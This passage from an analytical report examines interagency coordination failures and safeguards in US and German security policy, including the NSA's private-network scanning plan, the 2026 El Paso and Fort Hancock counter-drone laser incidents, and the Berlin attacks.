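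Janet Napolitano, who became secretary in 2009, ended the programme before the office could prove this. She had reviewed it at the urging of two members of Congress, Jane Harman and Norman Dicks, according to the ACLU's *DHS To Review Spy Satellite Program At Urging of Congresswoman*. She announced her decision on 23 June. According to GAO, she explained that the department would focus on other ways of sharing information that better met law enforcement's needs and protected civil liberties.

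Her explanation suggests that the office may have been less useful to the police than its planners had hoped. It also means that her decision did not settle whether police could lawfully use spy satellites at home. Ending the office protected Americans from a new kind of surveillance whose limits nobody had properly defined. Any harm from ending it is harder to estimate. There was still no organised process for requesting images, a gap the study group had identified, but that gap does not show how often anyone needed them.

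Lawyers for the military's Able Danger team wrote detailed rules before it began work in Texas, and the work went ahead. Homeland Security, by contrast, asked Congress to accept an office while some of its most important rules were still missing.

### The NSA and private networks

The private companies that run American power stations, banks and telephone networks are obvious targets for foreign hackers, but the NSA mostly conducts surveillance abroad. In 2011 the Pentagon began a pilot programme to use some of the NSA's knowledge inside the country. Internet providers scanned traffic to and from leading defence contractors for threats in the agency's library.

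The agency wanted to extend this approach. Nakashima (2012), in *White House, NSA weigh cybersecurity, personal privacy*, described a legislative proposal called Tranche 2, which would have covered an estimated 300 to 500 companies involved in critical infrastructure. Companies that failed to meet certain security standards within a year would have had to let their internet carrier or another private firm scan their networks using the government's threat data. The government would also have expected them to hand over evidence of possible attacks. The Department of Homeland Security, which helped develop the plan, would have chosen the companies.

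NSA officials argued that the scanning would be automatic, that analysts would look only at suspected threats, and that the system would block information identifying individual users. The agency's deputy director, John Inglis, said the NSA had never proposed that the government monitor private networks. This was true in the narrow sense that private companies would have operated the scanners. But the White House and the Justice and Commerce departments pointed out that the plan might let the government designate the big internet carriers as critical. In that case, the scanners could have covered virtually all internet traffic.

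President Obama had also publicly promised that the government would not monitor private networks for cybersecurity. Officials rejected the plan at a White House meeting in August 2011 because it looked too much like a breach of that promise. In January 2012, the White House blocked a draft Senate bill that would have let any government agency monitor private networks for threats and take countermeasures. The revised version gave those powers only to private organisations.

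Officials also worried about cost and whether the scanning would work. A report commissioned by the Pentagon had endorsed the idea behind the pilot programme but found its effectiveness uncertain, which is weak support for making hundreds of companies take part. But Alan Paller, of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, told Nakashima that the country was "desperately late" in requiring companies to give the government evidence of threats.

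Goldsmith, a law professor and former senior Justice Department official, argued in *White House Shoots Down NSA Efforts to Protect Private Domestic Networks* (2012) that the law was not the ultimate obstacle. He thought the public and many officials did not trust the NSA inside private American networks and did not believe the security benefits were worth the loss of privacy. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert who did trust the agency, told Nakashima that existing oversight was still not enough to reassure everyone else. A plan for an intelligence-run centre to test AI models, later rejected, again raised the question of what intelligence agencies should do for private industry.

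The Defense Department and Homeland Security jointly proposed Tranche 2, although Homeland Security officials still thought they should lead on protecting businesses, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Wants More Involvement In Networks Of Businesses* (2012). The president's staff turned it down after other departments objected. A single cybersecurity agency would probably have been turned down too, so the rejection was a political choice rather than a coordination gap.

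### SolarWinds and the domestic blind spot

In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in an update of software made by SolarWinds, an American company. The update left about 18,000 organisations vulnerable, according to Jack Reed's opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2021 (*To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command*). Most observers blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers broke into nine federal agencies and many other organisations, and used computers inside the United States to hide their activity.

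"It's not that we can't connect the dots," said Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command (Breaking Defense, 2021). "We can't see all the dots." He told senators that foreign hackers understood American law and exploited it. They could rent service from an American internet provider, do their work and shut everything down before anyone could get a warrant (CyberScoop, *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*).

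This blind spot is partly a coordination gap. The NSA may see an operation begin abroad and lose track of it when it reaches an American server, while the company that owns the server may not know that its customer is a foreign spy. A single body watching both sides of the border might recognise the pattern. But a merger would leave part of the problem, because the warrant requirement protects people at home whichever agency wants to search their communications. A combined NSA and FBI would still need a judge's approval, which could take longer than the hackers need to act.

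The SolarWinds hack is also poor evidence that the White House was wrong to reject Tranche 2. The plan would have covered companies in critical infrastructure, not the federal agencies that the hackers entered. It relied on detecting known threats, and the malicious code arrived in an apparently legitimate update from a trusted supplier. Goldsmith understood the plan as an attempt to extend parts of EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion detection system, to private companies. Federal agencies already had EINSTEIN, and it did not keep the hackers out. A broader programme might have detected suspicious traffic later, but this is speculation.

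Nakasone did not ask for the power to watch domestic networks. In Nextgov's *Director Says NSA's Domestic Surveillance Authority 'Rightly' Limited* (2021), he described his responsibilities as "rightly outside of the country" and suggested that partnerships with companies could give the government a better view. He repeated in April that he was not seeking new legal authority. He may have learned from his predecessor Keith Alexander, whom White House officials had warned to tone down his speeches about needing more powers. Still, his preference for working around the limit matters, because he was the official best placed to demand its removal.

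### Failures and safeguards

A refusal counts here as a failure if it held up work the government had reason to do and protected little that officials could not have protected another way. It counts as a safeguard if it stopped or slowed a project until its supporters dealt with a real danger. These are judgements, and the Predator case is the hardest to classify, because Tenet's questions were good but took too long to answer.

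| Project | Law | Lawyers' caution | Money | Political choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Predator, 2000–2001 | Officials decided that a CIA strike would be legal | Legal questions preceded the first unarmed flights | The CIA and the Pentagon disagreed over who would pay for a lost drone | Leaders did not settle who would fire | Failure, though technical problems mattered more |
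| Able Danger, 1999–2001 | A 90-day limit led to the deletion of data, but the rules allowed sharing with the FBI | Main cause: the Army unit withdrew over data about Americans | No significant part | No significant part | Safeguard that worked, at a cost of about three months; the alleged ban on FBI meetings is unsupported |
| National Applications Office, 2007–2009 | Police use of spy satellites raised unsettled questions | The department postponed police requests | Congress withheld funds to force a review | Main cause: the secretary ended the programme | Safeguard that worked |
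| NSA plan for private networks, 2011–2012 | Compulsory scanning required a new statute | The Justice Department objected to the plan's reach | The cost to companies was a lesser concern | Main cause: the White House rejected the plan | Safeguard that worked, though the domestic blind spot remained in 2021 |

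## What happens when several agencies may act in the same airspace?

In Texas in February 2026, agencies took conflicting actions because each could act without the others' consent, whereas the armed Predator and the NSA's plan for private networks had stalled because someone could refuse. Border officers fired a military laser near El Paso while the civilian aviation regulator was still checking whether it was safe, and the regulator responded by closing the city's airspace. About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border officers' agency.

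### Who held which power

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying and can close airspace. It cannot order anyone to shoot at a drone, or not to.

The military's power to act against drones comes from section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. The defence secretary may have a drone tracked, jammed, seized or destroyed if it threatens certain military sites or missions. An industry lawyer told Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*, that this is not a general power to police the sky. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed guidance that let commanders defend an area beyond the base fence and share drone-tracking data with other departments.

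Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. A section of the U.S. Code with the same title gives that department a similar power, which it can use to enforce the law, protect the public or deal with credible threats to certain sites.

Both statutes require coordination with the FAA when using these powers might affect aviation safety. Both also state that they give neither the FAA nor the two departments the other's authority. So the FAA could not forbid the departments to shoot, and the departments could not stop the FAA from closing the airspace.

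### El Paso

In January 2026 Hegseth signed an agreement to lend a counter-drone laser to Homeland Security, an official told Fox News. The military's border task force had no authority to shoot down drones in the area, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so its troops trained border officers, who did have that authority, to use the weapon.

The FAA had reason to worry, because a laser beam that misses its target keeps going. A drone expert quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) said this could blind pilots. According to Altman, the New York Times reported that the FAA was still assessing these risks and had warned the Pentagon that the FAA would have to close the airspace unless it got enough time and information. According to Texas Standard, the Pentagon replied in emails that it was within its rights, without really addressing the safety questions.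 The two sides were due to meet on 20 February.

Border officers fired the laser on 9 February, near the Army's Fort Bliss. Late the next evening the FAA closed the airspace within about ten miles of El Paso for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". KRDO noted that the closure would have ended on 21 February, the day after the meeting. This suggests that the FAA meant to keep aircraft away until the two sides had talked. Raw Story's *High-energy laser tests on a party balloon prompted decision to close airspace*, relaying CBS reporting, supports this reading. It reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told officials the restrictions would stay until the safety issues were resolved.

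The flight restrictions lasted about eight hours. The FAA lifted them after the White House intervened, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (2026). By then, airlines had cancelled fourteen flights, and air ambulances had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. A city councillor estimated that the full ten days of restrictions could have cost El Paso $40–50 million or more.

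Accounts of the episode differ on what the target was and whether the laser hit anything. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, said that the FAA and the military had stopped an incursion by cartel drones. But Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reported that an unnamed official had told NPR the target appeared to have been a party balloon. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said the cartel explanation was "not what we in Congress have been told". CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* reported that the laser had brought down at least one balloon, whereas *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that it had hit nothing.

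The Associated Press changed its account of what caused the closure. *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) first attributed it to Pentagon plans to test the laser, but a later version in The Texas Tribune reported that the Pentagon had let border officers use the laser. The Reuters report dates the closure to 18 February, which must be a mistake because several outlets covered it on the 11th. Officials also disagreed over whether the FAA had warned the White House. One told CNN that Duffy knew beforehand and "didn't tell anyone", and another blamed Bedford, according to KEYT.

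The cartel story is the least convincing of these accounts, because the administration offered no evidence for it and sources cited by several news organisations contradicted it. Cartel drones are still a real problem. Homeland Security counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024.

The airspace closure shows a coordination gap. A single body responsible for both drone defence and air traffic would have had to decide whether the laser was safe before firing it, and could have cleared a small area for a short time if it was unsure. Mistaking a balloon for a drone does not show such a gap, because a single agency with the same equipment could have made the same mistake.

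### Fort Hancock

On 26 February (the 25th, according to Reuters), soldiers shot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said that the drone had been in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. The FAA restricted flights below 18,000 feet in a small area around the town, this time without disrupting airlines.

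A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying there, so the soldiers treated the drone as unknown. FLYING Magazine's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* attributes this finding to a Pentagon official quoted in the New York Times. Reports disagree about the drone's value. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, described a small aircraft, while DroneXL (2026) called it a $30 million surveillance drone.

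The agencies' actions conflicted here because information was split between them. The December 2025 guidance already allowed the military to share its tracking data with Homeland Security, but it did not ensure that CBP would announce its own flights. A shared flight schedule would probably have saved the drone. It would not have prevented the closure at El Paso, where the FAA and the Pentagon already knew that they disagreed.

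### Coordination without approval

Under the military's statute, the defence secretary "shall coordinate" with the FAA before using the counter-drone power in ways that might affect aviation. The statute does not define the word or specify when coordination is complete. A duty to obtain approval would be clearer, because the FAA would either have agreed or not. As it stands, the Pentagon could cite its emails and the planned meeting as proof that it was coordinating, and the FAA could reply that its safety assessment was unfinished.

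The loan made it even less clear which department would coordinate with the FAA. The Pentagon exchanged the emails, but Homeland Security's officers fired the laser, and their department had its own duty to coordinate. Each department may have assumed that the other was dealing with the FAA, though the published accounts do not establish this.

Congress had strengthened the military's duty less than two months earlier. Since 18 December 2025, if the transportation secretary gives notice that the military's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the defence secretary must consult him to reduce the harm. The law still does not specify what happens if they fail to agree.

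Under this wording, the FAA can object to a shot but cannot stop it. It can only accept a risk that it has not finished measuring or move aircraft out of the way, and the dispute then disrupts passengers, hospitals and airlines. The FAA also had a recent reason not to rely on goodwill. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and investigators found that the FAA and the Army had not shared data on earlier close calls.

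Giving the FAA a veto would again let one agency block joint action. The FAA's main task is passenger safety, so it gains little from a successful shot at a smuggler's drone and might delay approval indefinitely. Asking permission for each shot would also be impractical, because Homeland Security detects roughly 148 drones a day near the border and each may be within range only briefly. A better rule is to approve a weapon and the conditions for its use in advance, then let operators decide when to fire under those conditions.

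| Rule | What the shooter must do | If the regulator objects | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the regulator about the action | The shot goes ahead | The regulator learns too late to move aircraft |
| Coordinate | Exchange information and try to settle objections | The shot may still go ahead | Conflicting action |
| Obtain approval each time | Wait for consent | The shot does not happen | Blocked joint action |
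| Obtain approval in advance | Keep to agreed conditions | The two sides settle the dispute before anyone needs to fire | Cases that the conditions did not foresee |

### The tests and the April agreement

The Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. The military said the tests would "specifically address FAA safety concerns" (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests*).

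DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that testers fired the laser for several seconds, at its maximum effective range, at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767. Defence officials said it did no damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the safety system would prevent the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut itself off unexpectedly, and the testers eventually worked out that it had picked up the signal of an unrelated plane approaching an Albuquerque airport, miles away.

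On 10 April the two agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said that the laser had proper safety controls and did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon would continue to coordinate with the FAA when using it. The agreement settled the factual question that had divided them in February. Officials did not expect further closures, according to an Associated Press report in Newsmax's *FAA* (2026).

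It is less clear how far the agreement changed who decides. Neither agency released the text when DefenseScoop asked for it. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) describes it as allowing pre-approved use under defined conditions, with the FAA overseeing all deployments. That would be close to approval in advance, but it goes further than the official statement, which mentions only continued coordination. The statement also does not cover how CBP should warn soldiers of its own drone flights, which was the problem at Fort Hancock. In June a New Mexico congressman proposed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on its coordination with other departments (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

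The agreement appears to have held so far, with no known repeat of the February closures. In late August service members used a laser to stop three suspected cartel drones (Lopez, 2026, *US military downs 3 suspected cartel drones with laser*). *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News, 2026) put the total at eleven drones in less than two weeks by early September. The 75% fall in drone activity is the military's own figure and covers a very short period, so it may partly reflect smugglers waiting or moving elsewhere. The military also plans to put lasers at the Cape Canaveral spaceport in Florida (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*). The agreement will face a harder test when the FAA objects to a new weapon or site that the Pentagon considers urgent.

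### Germany's constitutional limit

Germany has made such clashes less likely by restricting what soldiers may do at home. Policing belongs mainly to the sixteen states. Apart from defence, the constitution lets the armed forces use force inside the country only in a few situations, such as helping the police after a natural disaster or in a "particularly grave accident". This limit is separate from the rule that keeps intelligence and police apart. It is harder to change than the American Posse Comitatus Act because amending the German constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament.

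In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into a tower. Parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down in February 2006. It held that shooting down a hijacked airliner would treat the innocent people on board as mere objects, violating their human dignity and right to life. It also held that soldiers helping the police in a disaster could not use specifically military weapons. The first objection does not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board, but the second did, so the judgment still barred such soldiers from using military weapons against drones.

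The court relaxed the second objection in 2012. The armed forces may now use military weapons in such an emergency, but only as a last resort and in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In 2013 the court added that when a disaster affects more than one state, the federal cabinet must decide together, rather than the defence minister alone, even if time is short.

German law also has separate terms for the two duties that caused confusion in Texas. Acting *im Benehmen* with another body means consulting it and considering its views, while acting *im Einvernehmen* requires its consent. Under the 2005 act, when a state asked for military help, the defence minister had to act only *im Benehmen* with the interior ministry. The distinction does not settle disputes by itself, but it lets officials know whether they may go ahead without agreement.

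Germany's 2005 Aviation Security Act let the air force fire warning shots or force an aircraft to land, but these powers are of little use against a small drone. In January 2025, Olaf Scholz's cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers shoot down dangerous drones, but it lapsed with that February's election. Friedrich Merz's cabinet approved a new bill in November 2025 to let the armed forces use weapons against drones in support of the state police, as a last resort and to prevent a particularly grave accident. In October, it had approved a separate bill to give the federal police clearer powers to stop drones themselves.

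The high threshold protects against soldiers firing over German cities on a weak suspicion, as the border officers apparently did near El Paso. But a drone that is only watching a barracks or hovering near a runway may not seem dangerous enough to justify military force, and the police may not have the equipment to bring it down. The armed forces can lend them equipment, much as the Pentagon did in Texas, but someone would still have to check beforehand what a powerful jammer or laser might do to passing aircraft.

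## Do mergers, coordinators and joint centres close the gaps?

The April agreement between the Pentagon and the FAA covered only one weapon. After a disaster, governments usually attempt something bigger. They merge agencies, appoint a coordinator above them, bring their staff together in a joint centre, or require officials to serve outside their own organisation before promotion. Each remedy changes only some of the things that keep agencies apart.

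| Remedy | Powers | Budget | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger (US Department of Homeland Security, 2003) | One secretary can give orders to all the merged bodies | One department, though Congress still funds each body separately | No automatic change, because each body brings its own systems |
| Coordinator (US Director of National Intelligence, 2005) | Sets priorities but does not command the agencies' operations | Draws up a joint budget and can move limited sums | Can set common rules on access |
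| Joint centre (US National Counterterrorism Center and German Joint Counter-Terrorism Centre, both 2004) | Members keep their own powers | Members keep their own budgets | Large change, because staff can learn what other agencies hold |
| Forced joint service (Goldwater-Nichols Act, 1986) | One commander directs all the forces in a region | The services keep their own money | Indirect change, as officers learn each other's work |

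### The Department of Homeland Security

In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security out of all or parts of 22 agencies, with more than 170,000 staff. The department took in customs, immigration, the Coast Guard, airport security and disaster relief. It did not include the FBI or the CIA, whose failure to combine what they knew had prompted the reform. The founding law required the department to analyse intelligence on terrorism, but two months later President George W. Bush announced a separate centre for that work under the CIA's director.

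The merger did combine some work. Travellers arriving at an American airport used to meet separate inspectors for immigration, customs and agriculture, and one agency, CBP, now does all three jobs. But the merger also split work that one agency had done. The old Customs Service employed both the inspectors who opened containers and the investigators who followed up what they found. The department put the inspectors into CBP and most of the investigators into Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In 2005 the department's inspector general reported that cooperation between the two had suffered. In the freighter example, the officer who finds the machine parts and the officer who traces the buyer would now work for different agencies.

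GAO put the creation of the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003. It narrowed the entry as management improved, but the 2025 list still included the department's information technology and financial management. Congress did little to merge its own oversight of the department. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that called the department's leaders to appear, and most of the committees kept their share of that oversight.

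### The Director of National Intelligence

Congress was more cautious with intelligence. A December 2004 law created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to lead the country's intelligence agencies, a job the CIA's director had previously done while also running the CIA. The agencies stayed where they were, several of the largest inside the Defense Department. The DNI could take money from a department's intelligence budget without its head's consent only if the year's total was less than $150 million and less than 5% of that budget. The Pentagon's allies in Congress also secured a clause protecting the existing powers of department heads, the kind of concession Zegart's theory predicts at an agency's founding.

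In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a post that normally went to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told his staff to disregard Blair's instruction. The White House sided with Panetta.

A coordinator who cannot give agencies orders can still set common standards and decide who may read which files. GAO added the sharing of terrorism information to its high-risk list in 2005 and removed it in 2017, which is probably the best official evidence that coordination improved. But GAO assessed leadership, plans and progress against those plans, not how many attacks better sharing had prevented.

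### Goldwater-Nichols

Reformers most often cite the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 as their model. Its sponsors pointed to the failed hostage rescue in Iran and to the 1983 invasion of Grenada, where some Army units could not talk to Navy ships by radio. Each service controlled its officers' careers at the time, and a posting to a joint staff often hurt an officer's prospects.

The act strengthened the regional commanders, who direct Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine units together and answer to the defence secretary and the president. It made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser, so advice no longer had to be acceptable to every service. It also required most officers to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals. That requirement gives officers a personal reward for working with other services, which permission to share alone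 does not.

It is uncertain how much the act contributed to the quick victories in Panama in 1989 and Kuwait in 1991. Supporters cite both, but American forces had also benefited from years of higher spending, and in Kuwait they had months to prepare. The act's conditions are also hard to reproduce, because all the services already belonged to one department and the defence secretary could give orders to every side of a dispute. Nobody below the president has that authority over the Pentagon, the FBI and the FAA.

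The 2004 intelligence law copied the idea by requiring the DNI to make service in more than one agency a condition for some promotions. This gives ambitious analysts a reason to learn what colleagues in other agencies would find useful, but the agencies keep their separate budgets and commands.

### The airliner bombing that the joint centre missed

The same law gave a permanent legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), where analysts from many agencies work together under the DNI. Congress made it the government's primary organisation for analysing and combining intelligence on terrorism, but did not let its director run counter-terrorism operations. The centre was meant to bring together the kind of information that agencies had held separately in 2001.

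On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a hidden explosive on a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit. His father had spoken to American officials, and embassy staff in Nigeria had recommended putting the son on the no-fly list. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed fourteen failures, grouped below by the body responsible.

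| Body | Failures found by the committee |
|---|---|
| State Department | Did not revoke his visa |
| CIA | Did not send reports to all the relevant offices of its own; did not search other databases; did not circulate a key report until after the attack; searched too narrowly for his name; did not connect the reports it held |
| FBI | Gave an analyst a wrongly configured computer account, which hid relevant reports from her |
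| NCTC | Did not connect the reports; did not look for further evidence that could have put him on a watchlist |
| NSA | Did not pursue chances to collect more; did not nominate him for a watchlist on the basis of a partial identification |
| Several agencies | Left him off the watchlists; did not link or pass on reports that partly identified him; concentrated on threats inside Yemen |

Some of these failures resembled those of 2001, especially the CIA report that was never sent outside the agency. But both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reporting, and neither combined it. Blair told Congress that agencies had shared the intelligence but failed to connect and understand it. According to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), the 9/11 Commission's two former chairmen agreed and called for better analysis.

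Nobody at the NCTC put the reports together because, the committee found, no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The NCTC told the senators that no single body had "sole responsibility" for linking separate pieces of intelligence. Its daily threat reports covered only the most serious cases, and its watchlisting office processed the names it received without researching them further. Congress had therefore largely solved the analysts' problem of access, but nobody at the centre was assigned to pursue minor leads, even though the centre was supposed to do that work.

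A merged agency organised the same way would have failed too, and several items on the list, such as the FBI analyst's computer account, are ordinary mistakes. The White House (2010) review also found both human errors and systematic breakdowns. Intelligence officials reminded the committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

The fix was more specific than the original reform. The DNI's office said it had set up a team at the NCTC to pursue leads exhaustively and identify what other agencies should do next, the Daily Herald reported. Wider access to counter-terrorism files remained controversial even after the attack, and an outside panel led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, disagreed with one of the committee's recommendations for expanding it.

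### Two attacks in Berlin

Germany's Joint Counter-Terrorism Centre (GTAZ) brings together staff from 40 federal and state bodies. Because of the rule separating police from intelligence services, their officers prepare analyses in separate units before meeting in joint working groups. In 2016 the centre had no chief and no powers of its own, so if its members agreed that someone was dangerous, one of them still had to act under its own law.

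On 19 December 2016 Anis Amri, a Tunisian whose asylum claim had failed, drove a lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed twelve people. Members of the centre had discussed him repeatedly and thought he was unlikely to attack. *Erläuternde Sachverhaltsdarstellung zur öffentlichen Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2017), a report by the parliamentary panel that oversees the federal intelligence services, found that about 50 public bodies had dealt with him. He used at least five basic identities, but state police had established who he was by January 2016.

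Responsibility for him kept moving between states. North Rhine-Westphalia's police classed him as a dangerous Islamist in February 2016. Berlin took over in March because he was spending most of his time there, then took him off its list on 6 May. North Rhine-Westphalia put him back on its own list four days later. No state asked the federal criminal police to take over, so federal bodies only assisted.

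Berlin's police stopped following him after 15 June but monitored his communications until September. At the end of July, officers found him on a bus to Switzerland with two forged Italian identity cards. He was released after a night in prison because officials in North Rhine-Westphalia did not expect a court to let them hold him for deportation. In October, Tunisia confirmed his nationality, and the federal police passed this on to three states the same day.

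The agencies therefore shared information fairly well, at least by the standards of 2001. A national police force in charge of the whole case would not have handed it back and forth between states, so that part of the failure was a coordination gap. But such a force might still have misjudged Amri. Bruno Jost, whom Berlin's government appointed to investigate, concluded in 2017 that the city's police could probably have had him arrested for drug dealing on evidence from their own wiretaps. Berlin's state parliament later blamed both bureaucratic failures and a misreading of his behaviour, according to DW's *'Serious' errors led to Berlin terror attack* (2021).

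On 25 July 2026, a man drove a van into the area around Berlin's Christopher Street Day, the city's annual Pride parade. The suspected attacker, Abdul Ballout, had tried to join Islamic State, and the GTAZ had reportedly discussed him too (Il Foglio's *What do we know about the Islamist attack in Berlin?* (2026)). Berlin's police had classed him as dangerous in January. In May a youth court sentenced him to 22 months for preparing a serious act of violence, postponed the decision on whether he must serve them, and released him on conditions that included a deradicalisation programme. According to junge Welt's *Verschwiegene Ermittler*, the police at first tapped his phone, hid a camera near his home and followed him around the clock. They scaled this back after searching his home in early July and finding nothing suspicious.

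Politicians and the judiciary have since argued about who should have stopped him. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, blamed the court. Marcel Emmerich, a Green member of parliament, said the security agencies' danger rating had apparently never reached the judges. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *CSD Berlin*, Berlin's judiciary replied that a police detective had testified about Ballout and that the trial had covered how dangerous he was. It added that a criminal court can only judge the offences charged, and that police and prosecutors are responsible for preventing future ones.

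If Emmerich is right, the information was split between the police and a court, which do not meet in the GTAZ as equals. If the judiciary is right, everyone had the important facts, and the law or the judges' use of it left him free. The terrorism researchers Adrian Shtuni and Nicolas Stockhammer lean towards the second view. AK Polis' *Shtuni und Stockhammer im CTC Sentinel über das staatliche Systemversagen* (2026) summarises their finding that the court, the deradicalisation programme and the surveillance each fell short of what the authorities' own assessment called for. They see the same failure to act on a recognised danger in several German attacks since 2016. A joint centre can do little about that, because it gives its members better information but no new powers and no duty to use the powers they have.

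### The National Socialist Underground

Gaps can also arise where neither the military nor foreign intelligence is involved. Between 2000 and 2007, a neo-Nazi group that called itself the National Socialist Underground murdered ten people in Germany. Eight of the victims had Turkish roots, one was Greek and one was a German policewoman. The authorities learned of the group's existence only in November 2011, after two of its three core members died following a bank robbery.

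A federal parliamentary inquiry reported in 2013, and all parties supported its main findings. Nine of the murders involved the same pistol, so investigators knew they were connected. But the killings had taken place in five states, and each state's police had its own case. In 2006 the federal criminal police offered to lead a single investigation. The states opposed this, and their interior ministers settled for a steering group. Everyone in this dispute was a civilian police officer or an official in charge of police, and the forces were working on the same kind of crime with much the same powers.

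Domestic intelligence was divided too, since each state has its own office alongside the federal one. In 1998 an informant for Brandenburg's office reported that three fugitives from Thuringia were trying to obtain weapons. To protect him, the office would not release the report in a form that Thuringia's police could use. The rule separating police and intelligence made the handover harder but did not require this refusal.

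Merging the police forces would not necessarily have caught the killers, because the investigators shared a prejudice. They spent years looking for links to organised crime among the victims and their families. In 2006 Bavarian profilers suggested, correctly, that the killer might hate Turks. The investigators then commissioned another profile from a different state, which returned to organised crime, and the people in charge chose that explanation. Germany responded with a joint centre for right-wing extremism and a shared database of violent right-wing extremists, which address the divided files but not the prejudice.

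### What centralisation costs

When several agencies rely on a central body, they all inherit its mistakes. In 2002, the American intelligence agencies jointly produced an estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The State Department's analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and Energy Department specialists doubted that certain aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. These dissents did not change the main conclusion, but a fully merged service would have been less likely to produce them.

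A central office is also an easy target for political pressure. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the DNI, contradicted President Trump's stated reason for deporting alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Tulsi Gabbard, the DNI, dismissed the council's acting head soon afterwards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), John Sipher, a former CIA officer who wants to abolish the DNI's office, argues that it has become "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized".

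Joint systems can also spread a false suspicion further. The NCTC's database of known and suspected terrorists grew from about 550,000 people in 2009 to about 1.1 million by the end of 2013. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee studied fusion centres, local offices where police share information with Homeland Security. Officials had cancelled almost a third of the 610 draft reports it reviewed from a thirteen-month period, some because they might have violated people's rights. The subcommittee could not identify a report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee and had helped write the 2002 law, rejected the findings and said the centres had contributed to important cases.

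Defenders of central bodies need not oppose rival analysis. Two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, argued in their additional views on the 2009 bombing attempt that overlapping work is a valuable check but no substitute for giving one agency final responsibility. On this view, several agencies may study the same lead, but a named official must make sure someone follows it to the end. That would have helped in 2009, and it does not require abolishing a competing office.

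Supporters of reform also say that governments have seldom tried it in full. The DNI never controlled the agencies and the GTAZ never had a chief, so their failures may support the case for stronger institutions. This argument is fair up to a point, but it could excuse any result, since a reformer can always ask for more power after the next attack.

The usual response to concerns about liberties is to strengthen oversight along with the powers. A bill that the German parliament first debated in September 2026 would let the domestic intelligence service act covertly against attackers in special cases where the police cannot avert the danger. Dobrindt said the service should be able to defuse or swap a bomber's explosives, according to the Bundestag (2026). The bill would also move legal oversight to an independent council. It would narrow the gap between knowing about a threat and acting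 on it, but would weaken a boundary that Germany has kept since 1949, and opposition parties strongly criticised it.

The same bill would deliberately allow information to stay divided between federal and state offices. cash.ch's *Mehr Macht und mehr Kontrolle für die Geheimdienste* explains that the federal service could limit its cooperation with a state office when vital security interests were at risk. The government fears leaks if an extremist party enters a state government. Most of the other state offices would have to agree to the limits, except in an emergency.

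### Shrinking the coordinator

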